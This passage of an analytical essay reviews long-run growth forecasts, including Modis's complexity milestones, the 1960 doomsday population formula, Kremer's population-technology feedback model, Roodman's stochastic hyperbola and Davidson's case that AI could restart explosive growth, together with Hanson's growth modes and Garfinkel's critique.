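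| Milestone | Year | Gap to next (years) | Complexity added | Gap from the fitted curve (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9. Renaissance, printing | 1513 | 287 | 0.0035 | 318 |
| 10. Industrial Revolution | 1800 | 103 | 0.0097 | 149 |
| 11. Modern physics, cars, aircraft | 1903 | 46 | 0.0217 | 74 |
| 12. Nuclear energy, DNA, transistor | 1949 | 46 | 0.0217 | 42 |
| 13. Internet, human genome | 1995 | 28 | 0.0357 | 29 |
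| 14. AI | 2023 | unknown | unknown | 27 |

The curve puts the next milestone in 2050. Modis suggests it might combine bioengineering, neuroscience, nanotechnology and quantum computing. The two after that would come in 2085 and 2142, based on the same constants, which also appear in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*.

Even if this is right, the slowdown would be mild for a long time. Gaps of 27, 35 and 57 years are shorter than any gap before the 20th century.

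### Is there a peak in the data?

None of the 13 known values is lower than the one before it, and the last is the highest. The downward half of the bell curve comes entirely from the formula, which is symmetrical and so makes future gaps lengthen in the same way that past ones shortened.

Some evidence suggests that the rise has become less steep. Up to the Renaissance, each value was on average about 2.5 times the previous one. If that had continued after the Industrial Revolution, the next three gaps would have been about 42, 17 and 7 years. The actual gaps were 46, 46 and 28 years. So the case for a slowdown rests mainly on the last two gaps, both of which depend on what Modis counted as a milestone after 1949.

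The R² of 0.980 adds little support for the formula. The first nine values are all less than a tenth of the Internet's, so they barely affect R². It depends mostly on the other four values, and the formula has three adjustable constants with which to fit them.

The estimated peak has also moved later over time, from around 1990 in the 2002 paper to around 2015. The later date comes from a position of 13.71, which is about 70% of the way from the Internet to AI. When Modis applied his method to 13 events chosen by another writer, Richard Coren, the midpoint was around 1860. That is about 130 years before 1990, but he called the agreement between the two dates exceptionally good.

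Plotting against milestone number hides other possible explanations. If milestones kept arriving every 28 years, the next two would come in 2051 and 2079. If their rate kept growing exponentially in calendar time, doubling every 84 years as it has on average since the 19th century, they would come in about 2046 and 2065. The bell curve gives 2050 and 2085. A milestone around 2050 would therefore fit a slowdown, a steady pace or continued acceleration, and only the one after that could help distinguish between them.

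### What equal importance assumes

Modis's method can't account for differences in importance between milestones. If AI turned out to be a hundred times as important as the Internet, its complexity value would still depend only on the date of the next milestone. The value could be high because AI changed a great deal, or because an unrelated discovery followed soon after.

The assumption also makes recent values very sensitive to which milestones are listed. If Modis had counted the smartphone, in 2007, as a separate milestone, the Internet's gap would shrink from 28 years to 12 and its value would rise to 0.083, more than twice the fitted curve's maximum.

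His claim that complexity itself will fall comes instead from a change of definition. In 2002 he used 1 divided by the gap as the increase in complexity, and concluded that complexity would keep rising, but more slowly. From 2022 he defined complexity as the rate at which entropy grows, and read the same bell curve as the level of complexity. In his calculation, every milestone still adds complexity, so it gives no reason to expect a fall. The main support for a fall is the analogy with mixing coffee and cream, which describes a closed system.

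### Where the papers place AI

| Paper | AI's place on the curve | Next milestone |
|---|---|---|
| Modis, 2002 | Not mentioned as a milestone | 2038 |
| Modis, 2012 | Not yet a milestone | 2033 |
| Modis, 2020 update | Possible part of the next milestone | About 2033 |
| Modis (2023), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Complexity* | Start of the decline, adding somewhat less than the Internet | About 2052 |
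| *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, 2025 | Near the maximum, adding slightly more than the Internet | 2050–2052 |
| Modis, 2026 | End of the maximum, adding more than the Internet | About 2050 |

AI's rank changes because the two forecasts for the next milestone differ by two years. If the milestone arrives in 2052, AI's gap will be 29 years, one more than the Internet's, so AI adds less than the Internet. If it arrives in 2050, the gap will be 27 years and AI adds more. Neither forecast is nearly precise enough to support a ranking.

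The bell curve predicted that the next milestone would come 38 years after the Internet, and the exponential curve predicted about 13. Modis dates AI to 28 years after the Internet, which is closer to the bell curve's prediction. That is a modest success for Modis, although he chose AI as the milestone and dated it himself.

### LePoire's nested S-curves

David LePoire, in *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History*, builds one large S-curve out of smaller ones. He divides history into the stages of life, humans and civilisation, which began roughly 5 billion, 5 million and 5,000 years ago and stored information in DNA, brains and writing. Each stage has about six steps, and each step is about a third as long as the last, so change becomes a thousand times faster over a whole stage. The steps in the current stage are cities, commerce, science, industry and information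 technology.

Another two stages on this pattern would last five years and then two days. LePoire, in *Potential Economic and Energy Indicators of Inflection in Complexity*, argues that this would leave too little time to develop and test new technologies, so the acceleration must end. That is a good argument as long as people do the developing and testing, but it is weaker if machines take over that work, as they would in an intelligence explosion.

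LePoire combines hyperbolic and logistic growth in one equation, where y is the fraction of the ceiling reached so far and k is a constant:

dy/dt = k·[y(1 − y)]²

When y is small, the equation is almost the same as dy/dt = k·y², which gives a hyperbola. As y approaches its ceiling of 1, growth slows toward zero. The percentage growth rate peaks when y is a third of the ceiling, and the absolute increase peaks at half.

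The equation shows how history could follow a hyperbola for billions of years without ever exploding. A slowdown is hard to predict because growth is only 2% slower than on the pure hyperbola at 1% of the ceiling, and 19% slower at 10%. Anyone with noisy data from that period would have little chance of estimating the ceiling.

To find out whether the inflection has arrived, LePoire looks at several other trends:

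- **Energy.** People in western Europe used about 500 watts each in the late Renaissance. Americans used about 3,500 watts by 1860 and later about 15,000. Since the oil crises of the 1970s, greater efficiency has partly taken the place of using more energy.
- **Economic growth.** Growth in developed countries has been slower since the 1970s, especially after allowing for environmental damage.
- **Physics.** Discoveries in fundamental physics follow an S-curve with its midpoint around 1925, when relativity, quantum mechanics and nuclear physics were developing together.
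- **Environmental problems.** Public concern peaked around 1915, 1972 and 1995. New problems arose faster during the century but took longer to solve.

These trends suggest that some kinds of growth have slowed, but they don't point to a shared inflection. The midpoint for physics is 75 years before 2000, the date LePoire uses for technology as a whole. His economic evidence is also mixed. He expected poorer countries to catch up as innovation slowed in the leading countries, but in his data the leaders were still pulling ahead.

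Forecasts based on S-curves can fail. In the 1970s the physicist Cesare Marchetti used S-curves to predict that coal would lose its share of world energy to natural gas and nuclear power, but LePoire reports that the shares stayed roughly constant after 1980.

LePoire expects progress to continue. If the inflection came in 2000, the 21st century would roughly mirror the 20th, with change still rapid but no longer accelerating. Half of all discoveries would remain to be made, and three more stages would follow. The next stage would join people more closely with biotechnology and computers.

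### Korotayev's reading of the hyperbola

Andrey Korotayev, who fitted the end dates of 2027 and 2029, also thinks the acceleration is over. His *Complexity growth patterns in the Big History* (2024) describes development on Earth as accelerating for about 4 billion years, until the early 1970s. On this reading, the end date marks roughly when the old pattern has to end, and the change began half a century earlier.

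The milestone lists can't show that anything changed in the 1970s, because the last gap in both lists runs from 1950 into the 1990s and the hyperbola fits it well. Support for a change in the 1970s has to come from other series, above all world population, whose growth rate peaked in the 1960s. LePoire, in *Tickling the Dragon's Tail of Complexity*, uses that peak as his model for what will happen to technology.

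Korotayev also finds that new developments slowed in the early universe. Their rate fits C/(t − t*), where t* now lies at the beginning, with an R² of 0.999996. This curve is his other hyperbola reversed in time, and developments spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale would again be enough to produce it.

### New curves on top of old ones

Ray Kurzweil accepts that each technology follows an S-curve, but denies that overall progress must therefore level off. In a reply to Jaron Lanier, he lists five kinds of computing hardware from the 20th century: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. When engineers could no longer shrink vacuum tubes, they switched to transistors. He argues that the pressure to find a replacement grows as a technology nears its limit, so a series of S-curves can add up to a continuing exponential. He expected three-dimensional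 chips to come next.

Modis answers that a series of S-curves forms a larger S-curve, which also has a ceiling. Growth in a finite world must eventually level off, and Kurzweil agrees that exponential growth will end. They disagree about how far away the ceiling is. We can't tell from the existence of a ceiling whether machines will level off just above human ability or a million times beyond it.

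Modis's limit of 14-fold further growth depends on the idea that growth has little effect until it reaches about a tenth of its ceiling. That may be true of his example, a tree seedling that a rabbit can still eat, but it isn't true of population, even in his own data. The 150 million people alive at the time of Christ were less than 2% of his lower ceiling, and they had already built empires. Kurzweil points out that three doublings of the early Internet, from 10,000 computers to 80,000, mattered to only a few thousand scientists, while three doublings from 10 million changed the world. The effect depended on the number of users, and people could see it without knowing the ceiling.

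LePoire's stages also give some support to Kurzweil's side. In *Expansion and Integration Phases in the Major Stages of Big History*, each stage begins with rapid expansion and then slows as its parts become integrated, which prepares the way for the next stage. A slowdown in the present stage could therefore come just before another acceleration.

Five replacements in computing don't guarantee a sixth, and some technologies have levelled off without being replaced. Kurzweil concedes that transport is at the top of its S-curve, and explains that communication now meets many of the needs that travel used to. That explanation is plausible, but it also lets him leave out the trends that stopped.

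### The next ten years

| View | Expectation up to 2036 |
|---|---|
| Modis | No milestone comparable to the Internet or AI, since the next is due around 2050 |
| LePoire | Change about as fast as in the late 20th century, without further acceleration |
| Korotayev | The end dates of 2027 and 2029 pass without an explosion |
| Kurzweil | Computing keeps improving exponentially, with human-level AI by 2029 and the singularity still to come in the 2040s |

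An uneventful decade would not settle much, because Korotayev's dates could pass without an explosion whether growth was levelling off or continuing exponentially. A new milestone would be more informative. If one arrived in 2036, 13 years after the AI milestone, AI's complexity value would be 0.077, twice the peak of Modis's curve.

However, Modis's method might not count such an event separately, because he merges developments that fall close together. He would probably treat the AI results of 2026 as part of the AI milestone and move its date slightly later. That would lengthen the gap after the Internet and make growth appear slower.

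## Population, output and the feedback behind acceleration

World population is better than a list of milestones for testing whether history accelerated along a hyperbola, because nobody has to judge which events mattered. Population might have grown this way because more people have more ideas, and ideas such as ploughing and irrigation allow the land to feed more people.

### The doomsday formula

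In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois published a formula for world population in the journal *Science*:

N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here N is the number of people and t is the date in years. The bracket reaches zero at t = 2026.87, when the formula gives an infinite population. The paper is titled *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026* after that date.

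Biologists usually expect crowding to slow a population's growth, producing a logistic curve. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot suggested that humans are different because they communicate and cooperate, so a larger population may be better at keeping its members alive. So they let the growth rate rise with population, and fitted the constants to 24 estimates for dates between the time of Christ and 1958. The formula typically missed these estimates by about 7%. By their calculation, Charlemagne could have used it to predict the date when the formula makes population infinite to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30.

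The date passed three weeks ago. At the start of 2025, 1.87 years before that date, the formula gave 1.79 × 10^11 / 1.87^0.99, or about 96 billion people. Statistics Times' *World population* (2026) gives 8.23 billion for that year, based on UN projections.

| Year | Formula (billions) | UN estimate (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
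| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2025 | 96 | 8.2 |

For more than thirty years, population stayed ahead of the formula's predictions. In 1987 Umpleby published "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" in *Science*. According to Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, population was still ahead in 1994, roughly halfway to the end date. It fell behind the predictions soon afterwards.

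The population growth rate peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and averaged about 1.8% in the 1980s, while the formula required 2.1% in 1980 and 2.7% in 1990. The formula's failure was visible in the growth rate well over a decade before total population fell below the level it predicted.

The milestone curves could fail in the same way. Korotayev points out that von Foerster's equation closely resembles his own hyperbolas, which end in 2027 and 2029, and he takes the similarity as a sign of a general law. But population stopped following its curve about thirty years before the end date, without exploding or collapsing.

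Population growth slowed because women had fewer children, not because of hunger or overcrowding. The average fell from 4.97 children per woman in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s. Von Foerster and his colleagues had calculated that the birth rate would need to fall by about half for the population to stop growing, and they imagined a control mechanism, a "peoplo-stat", to achieve this. IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) reports that the birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960. Population is still growing by about 0.8% a year, partly because people live longer. The United Nations (2024) expects it to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. Its *World Population Prospects 2024* puts the chance of a peak this century at 80%, up from an estimate of about 30% a decade earlier.

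### Kremer's explanation

Von Foerster's formula described the acceleration but had little theory behind it. The economist Michael Kremer supplied a theory in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), deriving almost the same curve from two assumptions about people and technology.

He starts with the output of a world that has a fixed amount of land:

Y = A·p^α

where Y is output, A is the level of technology and p is population. The constant α is less than 1 because each extra worker on the same land adds less than the one before. Income per person is Y/p, or A·p^(α−1).

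The first assumption comes from Thomas Malthus. When income rises above the level that keeps population steady, population grows until income falls back to that level. Population is then proportional to A^(1/(1−α)), so

growth rate of p = (growth rate of A)/(1 − α)

If α is 2/3, technology that is 1% better ends up supporting about 3% more people, none of them any richer.

The second assumption is that each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many people there are. An idea also differs from a field or a plough in that any number of people can use it at once. (Economists call this being non-rival.) A population twice as large therefore makes twice as many inventions, and everyone benefits from all of them:

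growth rate of A = g·p

where g measures how inventive each person is. Putting the two together gives

growth rate of p = [g/(1 − α)]·p

This is hyperbolic growth with b = 1. Von Foerster's fit corresponds to a b of 1.01.

### Testing it on a million years of population

Kremer compared population with its later growth rate over 37 periods, starting in 1 million BCE. Each additional billion people was associated with annual growth about half a percentage point higher. A million years ago, the population was about 125,000 and grew by 0.0003% a year. It was 170 million in the year 1, growing by 0.06% a year, and 3 billion in the 1960s, growing by 2%. If this pattern still held, today's population of 8.3 billion would be growing by about 4.3% a year, five times the actual rate.

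The early figures are very rough, but the case for acceleration doesn't depend on their accuracy. If population had always grown by even 0.1% a year, 125,000 people would have become 8 billion in about 11,000 years. The acceleration also began before the Industrial Revolution. By Kremer's figures, growth averaged less than 0.001% a year before 10,000 BCE, 0.037% from then until the year 1, and 0.073% from the year 1 to 1600. Such rough data can't reliably show whether growth sped up smoothly or in a few steps.

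Separate evidence supports the Malthusian assumption. Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, compared countries in the centuries before 1500 and found that those with better land and technology had denser populations but not significantly higher incomes.

### Regions that the sea cut off

World population provides only one history to study, and a third factor could have driven both population and technology. Kremer therefore compared regions that had developed separately. Around 10,000 BCE, at the end of the last ice age, melting ice sheets raised the sea level, flooding land bridges and ending nearly all contact between the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island, a small island near Tasmania. If these regions began with similar technology and population density, the larger ones had more people and should have progressed faster.

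Around 1500, when contact resumed, the regions ranked in technology as he expected. The Old World was the most advanced, followed by the Americas, where the Aztecs and Maya had cities, farming and calendars. Australia's people were hunter-gatherers, and Tasmania's lacked even the boomerang and the spear-thrower. The last inhabitants of Flinders Island had died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off.

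| Region | Land area (million km²) | People per km² around 1500 | Kremer's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 (used to set the model) |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |

If land area made no difference, the chance of the four inhabited regions falling into this order would be 1 in 24, or 1 in 120 with Flinders Island included. This is the paper's most original evidence, but it covers only five cases, and large regions have other advantages. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) notes that Eurasia seems to have had better plants and animals to domesticate than Australia, which might be enough to explain why Australians didn't take up farming.

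The model also predicts the regions' population densities less well than their ranking. It gives the Americas less than a sixth of their estimated density, and it matches the Old World only if people were about six times as inventive as the worldwide data imply. Kremer suggests that errors in the ancient population figures and differences in land quality could explain part of the gap.

Population size alone can't explain the acceleration either. In *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?*, Jones (1999) built a model with the same feedback between people and ideas, and found that it reproduced modern growth only when institutions also improved. The most important change in his simulation was that inventors came to receive a larger share of what their inventions produced.

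### Why the loop broke

In Kremer's simple model, population immediately grows to the size that technology can support. In his more realistic version, this takes time, so as technology advances faster, population growth can't keep pace and income per person rises. Above a certain income, people start to have fewer children. Economists have proposed several reasons for this, including that parents with higher wages give up more income when they spend time on childcare, and that parents choose to educate a few children well.

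Population growth then slows, as it has since the late 1960s. On this account, the feedback behind the hyperbolic growth eventually ends it by making people rich. Kremer knew about falling fertility when he wrote the paper, so he was explaining the slowdown rather than predicting it.

### Adding chance to the curve

Output might be a better guide than population to a society's capacity for innovation, since a richer society can afford more research. Roodman fitted a hyperbolic model to estimates of world output from 10,000 BCE onward in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), the technical paper behind his graphs. He found b = 0.55, which means the growth rate doubles each time output rises about 3.5-fold.

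Roodman's model is stochastic, meaning that it includes chance. Random shocks push output up or down at every moment, and their effects last. A plague, for example, lowers output, and lower output grows more slowly. Running the model thousands of times from the same starting point therefore gives thousands of different histories. In one simulation, output explodes by 3000 BCE, perhaps because someone in that world invented the wheel a thousand years earlier. In others, it hasn't exploded by 5000 CE.

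Including chance in the model lets it handle data points that are thousands of years apart in antiquity and ten years apart today. It also lets Roodman measure how unusual an event was, instead of treating any gap between the curve and the data as an error. For example, output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of the histories simulated from earlier data.

Starting from 10,000 BCE, the median date of explosion is 1527. Starting from actual output in 2019, it is 2047, and the chance that output never explodes is about 1 in 10^69. Roodman had hoped that adding chance would make infinity merely possible. That tiny probability holds only if the model is correct, and there are good reasons to doubt that it is:

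- The date moves with the data. Including estimates back to 1 million BCE gives 2041, and also using annual figures after 1950 gives 2060.
- With those longer series and annual figures, the model gives a 98% chance that the economy of 1 million BCE would never have taken off.
- Fitted to population alone, the model puts the median explosion in 2175. Fitted to income per person, it puts it before 6600 BCE.
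- Growth since 1960 has been slower than the model predicts from earlier data.

The last problem affects the end date directly. On a hyperbola with b = 0.55 and 28 years left before the end date, output should have been growing by about 6.5% a year in 2019. But it had doubled since 2000, an average of about 3.7% a year. Restarting the curve at that rate moves the end date to around 2069, and restarting it at 2% moves the date to around 2110.

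### Is steady growth the real puzzle?

Income per person in the United States has grown an average of 1.7% a year since 1820, with no lasting acceleration. This looks like strong evidence against hyperbolic growth. Roodman replies that economists have a good theory of accelerating growth but no equally simple theory of steady growth.

He illustrates the first half of this with an economy that has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation it invests enough to double all four. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. The next generation has four times as much to invest, so it adds four units to each input instead of one. Each input reaches 6, and output is 6 × 6, or 36. Output grew fourfold in the first generation and ninefold in the second.

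The standard model, which Robert Solow developed in the 1950s, avoids this by assuming that labour and technology grow at fixed rates regardless of output. Growth settles at a steady rate because of that assumption. If all the inputs respond to output, growth stays constant only when the model's constants balance exactly, and otherwise the economy explodes or shrinks.

Davidson thinks the best candidate explanation for steady modern growth is that ideas get harder to find while the number of researchers keeps rising. If each 1% improvement in technology takes more work than the last, an exponentially growing research workforce can produce steady progress. He gives this explanation about a 75% chance of being right. It implies that growth will slow during this century, because population growth is slowing.

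Roodman objects that US population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while income growth held steady. But the number of researchers can grow faster than the population as long as the share of people who go into research keeps rising. That share can't rise forever, so the steady income growth may well be temporary, though it doesn't follow that growth will speed up next.

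### When the explosion uses up its own supplies

Roodman also added natural resources to a version of the model with several inputs and no randomness. Resources start out plentiful and renew themselves slowly, by 0.1% a year, while production uses them up. At first the slow increase in resources makes the take-off come about a thousand years earlier. Then output rises so fast that it exhausts the resources, and the economy collapses to almost nothing.

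He hopes this is unrealistic, and it probably is, since nobody in the simulation conserves anything or switches to another source of energy as supplies run down. But the same feedback can produce a spike and a crash while output stays finite, so the impossibility of infinite output is not a reason to reject every accelerating model.

### Buying researchers

In a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Davidson explains in full how AI could restart the loop. He calls an input "accumulable" if more output leads to more of it. Factories are accumulable because companies invest some of what they earn in building more. People were accumulable for most of history because more food meant more surviving children. This stopped being true in developed countries around 1880, when rising output began to bring fewer births. Extra output then made people richer and better educated without increasing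 their number.

If a machine could do a worker's or researcher's job, its earnings could be used to build more machines like it. Suppose each machine costs $100,000 to build and earns $20,000 a year after running costs. If the owner spends all the earnings on more machines, their number grows by 20% a year. If research then doubles what each machine earns, their number grows by 40% a year. Better technology therefore makes the machine workforce grow faster, including the machines that do the research. When the same improvement doubles a human worker's earnings, it makes that worker richer but doesn't add workers in this way.

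The example assumes that machines can do every part of the job, and that the price of chips and electricity doesn't rise as the owner buys more. Either assumption could fail. A few tasks that only people can do might hold back everything else, which is one of the main objections Davidson considers.

World population has increased more than sixfold since 1875, yet income in the richest countries still grows by about 2% a year. If ideas get harder to find, a research workforce that grows at a constant rate is enough only for steady progress. For progress to speed up, the workforce has to grow at an increasing rate, which human populations can't do because people have fewer children as they get richer. Machine researchers might make that possible if output can be used to buy more of them.

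Davidson defines explosive growth as more than 30% a year, about ten times the present rate, and asks whether it could happen by 2100. He finds that many models designed to explain the steady growth of the last century also predict explosive growth once machines can replace workers. His argument is much stronger than one based on a curve fitted to ancient history, because it doesn't depend on estimates of output in 5000 BCE.

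Still, he considers explosive growth plausible but far from certain, and stagnation plausible too. In the survey of economic forecasters that he cites, every respondent thought it at least 90% likely that growth in income per person would average less than 5% a year until 2100. The survey gave them data on the 20th century only and didn't mention AI, so it is weak evidence of what they would expect if machines could do most work.

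### What history can say about the timing

Roodman's model gives a median date of 2043 for the first year of growth above 30%, with an 80% range from 2034 to 2065. Davidson doesn't accept this as a forecast, because the model behaves as if extra output still produced extra people. That makes it a poor guide to growth since 1900, though it may become relevant again if AI restores the feedback loop. The model can't be used to predict when that will happen, because data on past output don't measure how close machines are to doing research.

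Human history may not be a good guide to how fast growth would accelerate if machines restored the feedback between output and the number of researchers. A child takes about twenty years to become a researcher, while a company can copy a program as soon as it has a computer to run the copy. But the remaining research may be harder than the research behind early inventions such as the plough. An exponent estimated from human history depends on both how fast people reproduce and how hard inventions are to make, and both could change.

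Davidson's other reservation is about growth before 1900. He thinks the feedback loop between people and ideas probably played an important part, but most research on very long-run growth emphasises a structural change in the economy around the Industrial Revolution. If the growth rate rose mainly in one or two steps, with long periods of steady growth between them, a smooth hyperbola is the wrong curve to extend. Another step would still be possible, and anyone ruling it out would have to explain why the earlier steps happened but no more will.

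## Whether history moved in separate growth modes

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) fits two million years of world output with three successive growth modes: foraging, farming and industry. Each mode has a steady doubling time, and farming and industry each grew more than a hundred times faster than the mode before.

### Three exponentials

Hanson used 54 estimates of world output. Most came from the economist Brad De Long, who estimated ancient output from population figures by assuming that faster population growth meant higher income per person. For dates before 10,000 BCE, Hanson used only two population estimates, of about 10,000 people in 2 million BCE and half a million in 750,000 BCE.

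His first model is a plain sum:

output = A·2^(t/230,000) + B·2^(t/860) + C·2^(t/58) + D·2^(t/15)

Here t is time in years, and A, B, C and D set the size of each part of the economy. A part that doubles quickly can be too small to notice for a long time and then overtake the rest within a few doublings. While one part dominates, the total grows at a nearly steady rate.

The part that doubles every 58 years and dominates from 1730 to 1903 is hard to match with anything in history. It seems to be needed only because a plain sum can't make the change from farming to industry slow enough. Hanson therefore preferred a model with three modes and an adjustable speed of transition.

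| Mode | Doubling time | Became dominant | Growth in output | Speed-up over previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE | 480-fold | 150-fold |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE | 190-fold | 250-fold |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | 590-fold by 2000 | 140-fold |

The speed-up for foraging compares it with the growth of animal brains, whose maximum size doubled about every 34 million years after the Cambrian explosion. Brain size is a different quantity, so only the other two speed-ups compare growth rates of the same quantity.

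The three-mode model has an average error of 1.7%, compared with 10% for the best-fitting hyperbola, which reaches infinity in 2004. But the three-mode model has eight adjustable constants and a simple hyperbola has at most three, so we would expect it to fit more closely. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds that growth rates in De Long's series rise roughly in proportion to the size of the economy, as they do in hyperbolic growth.

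### Why farming came suddenly and industry gradually

To control the speed of a transition, Hanson combines an old mode x and a new mode y as

(x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

If a = 1, this is the plain sum. The total growth rate is an average of the two modes' growth rates, weighted by x^a and y^a. A larger a gives the larger mode more weight, which makes the transition sharper, while an a close to 0 stretches it out.

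The fit gives a = 2.4 for the change to farming and 0.094 for the change to industry. With these values, the growth rate took about 2,400 years to go from a tenth to nine-tenths of the way between the foraging rate and the farming rate. The same part of the change to industry takes about 430 years. Relative to the growth that came before, though, the change to farming was far more abrupt, because 2,400 years is only about 1% of a foraging doubling time, while 430 years is nearly half of a farming doubling time.

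Hanson's explanation is that farmers and foragers competed for the same land and labour, so farming replaced foraging, whereas farming and industry helped each other. Better farming freed workers for factories, and factories made better tools for farms.

In the model, the midpoint of the change to industry falls in 2020, so much of the modern economy would still belong to the old mode. Hanson suggests that the new mode may really be the growth of science through networks of specialists. He cites what he calls weak evidence that the number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when the world economy took about a century to double.

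### Extrapolating to the next mode

If the next speed-up matches one of the three in the table, the doubling time falls from 6.3 years to 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks. In Hanson's example, a new mode starts to affect growth noticeably in 2041, and by 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

The narrow range is misleading. Even if all speed-ups come from the same distribution, the next one has only a 50% chance of falling between the smallest and largest of three earlier ones. Leaving out the comparison with brains lowers the chance to one in three. The plain sum fits the data almost as well as the three-mode model, and its speed-ups imply that the next doubling time could be anywhere from about three weeks to four years.

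The start date of the next mode is even less certain. If industry had lasted for as many doublings of output as foraging or farming did, the next mode would have begun in 1976 or 1996. If we count only the doublings of the industrial part of output after it became dominant, the date becomes 2067 or 2075.

Hanson also tested the models on data up to 1900. The plain sum predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, and output actually grew 37-fold. The three-mode model predicted only 22-fold growth, mainly because it put the midpoint of the change to industry in 2060 instead of 2020.

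If the later date were right, growth in 2020 would have been halfway between the farming and industrial rates, at about 5.7% a year. It actually averaged about 3.7% between 2000 and 2019. Refitting the model would probably move the midpoint later again, and might lengthen the industrial doubling time, which the forecast of a two-week doubling time depends on.

Hanson's own forecasts have varied. In June 1998, Hanson (1998), in *Long-Run Growth Trends*, expected a new mode within about 50 years, doubling every one month to four years. The December 2000 version of his main paper says that the data "weakly suggests" a mode within a century that doubles in days, as Hanson puts it in the abstract. In 2008 he named machine intelligence of at least human level as a technology that could bring it about, in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*. Econlib (2008) quotes that article as predicting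 a speed-up of 60- to 250-fold, from a doubling time of 15 years to one of a week to a month. (Dividing 15 years by those factors gives three weeks to three months. The shorter times follow if one starts from 6.3 years.)

In his 2023 restatement, quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, he is more cautious about both date and speed. He expects a transition that begins sometime in the next few centuries and lasts about a decade, after which the economy may double every few months or faster. He considers AI the most likely cause, perhaps in the form of software copies of human brains, and thinks another transition might follow within a year or two.

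The critic who quotes Hanson asks how we can know when such a trend applies. To estimate whether a 100-megaton bomb could wipe out humanity, we would work out what the bomb does rather than use the pace of past economic transitions. Hanson replies that his critic offers no other basis for estimating the rates. Two transitions are some evidence for someone who knows nothing else, but even modest evidence about how AI systems work could reasonably outweigh them.

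### How good are the ancient figures?

Both the hyperbola and the growth modes depend on estimates of how many people lived thousands of years ago. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) reports that, as far as he could tell, Kremer's figures for 10,000 BCE to 400 BCE all derive from one speculative paragraph in an older book. De Long's output figures are no more reliable, since he calculated them from population.

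Some newer population estimates use archaeological remains. Researchers count the bones and pieces of charcoal from each period, correct for remains that have disappeared, and use the result as a rough guide to population. Garfinkel found that most of these records show a sharp surge, often followed by flat or falling numbers. The researchers commonly attribute the surge to the start of intensive farming. That would fit separate growth modes better than steady acceleration.

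Paul Christiano, who debated the essay with Garfinkel in the comments, doubts that such records can measure changes in growth, because people who change their way of life also leave different things behind. He also points out that a hyperbolic model with random shocks produces surges and pauses of its own. Garfinkel thinks there is about a one in three chance that the records are useless for choosing between the two views.

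Another commenter explains that genetic estimates measure "effective" population size, which depends on genetic diversity. It can fall while the number of people rises, for example when a growing tribe wipes out its neighbours. Hanson's figure of 10,000 people in 2 million BCE rests on genetic evidence, so the starting point of his foraging mode is very uncertain.

### Did growth speed up before 1500?

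Everyone in this debate agrees that growth was much faster after 1800 than in ancient times, but they disagree about the farming era. If growth was hyperbolic, the growth rate should have risen during that era as the population grew, but if farming was a separate growth mode, the rate should have stayed about the same.

In Kremer's figures, population grew about twice as fast between the year 1 and 1600 as it had before, but this depends heavily on his estimate of 170 million people in the year 1. If the true number was 280 million, the growth rate was about 0.042% a year in both periods. Other published estimates for that year are around 300 million. Christiano accepts that an error of this size is plausible and that the figures are therefore weak evidence on whether growth accelerated before 1500.

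Garfinkel also estimated b, the strength of the feedback from size to growth, using population figures for 10,000 BCE to 1700. He got a range of roughly −0.2 to 0.5, which includes steady exponential growth (b = 0). When he gave longer periods more weight, b was clearly above 0 for most of the series, but mainly because of one data point, covering 10,000 to 5000 BCE. Without that point, b was not clearly above 0 until about the Industrial Revolution.

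Adding the modern data doesn't help to choose between the models. If population had not grown at all before 1700 and had then grown at 2% a year, the same method would still estimate b to be above 0, implying hyperbolic growth even though the growth rate had changed only once.

In a comment on the essay, Roodman objects that much of it tests whether b is 1, as in Kremer's model, when any value above 0 leads to a singularity. His estimate of b for output is 0.55, only just outside Garfinkel's range for population. So the data before 1700 are evidence against Kremer's model, but are hardly enough to distinguish Roodman's lower value of b from steady growth.

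Roodman also says that we can't judge a curve's fit without stating what kinds of error we expect. If a curve may miss the data by any amount, every curve fits. Kremer checked whether his errors looked random, and Roodman built random shocks into his model, but Hanson did neither.

### Was the Industrial Revolution a one-off?

Garfinkel tentatively thinks that the Industrial Revolution changed how growth worked. Most leading economic historians he has read agree. Robert Allen, for example, argues that expanding trade raised English wages, which made labour-saving machines worth inventing, and that cheap coal made them worth running. This led to a self-sustaining process of innovation that later spread to other countries.

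The location of the Industrial Revolution is Garfinkel's best evidence against a simple link between population and ideas. A very large share of the key inventions came from Britain, while China, with about 30 times as many people, seems to have made little technological progress in the same period. North and South Korea also show how much institutions can matter, since South Korea's economy may have grown about ten times as fast for much of their history.

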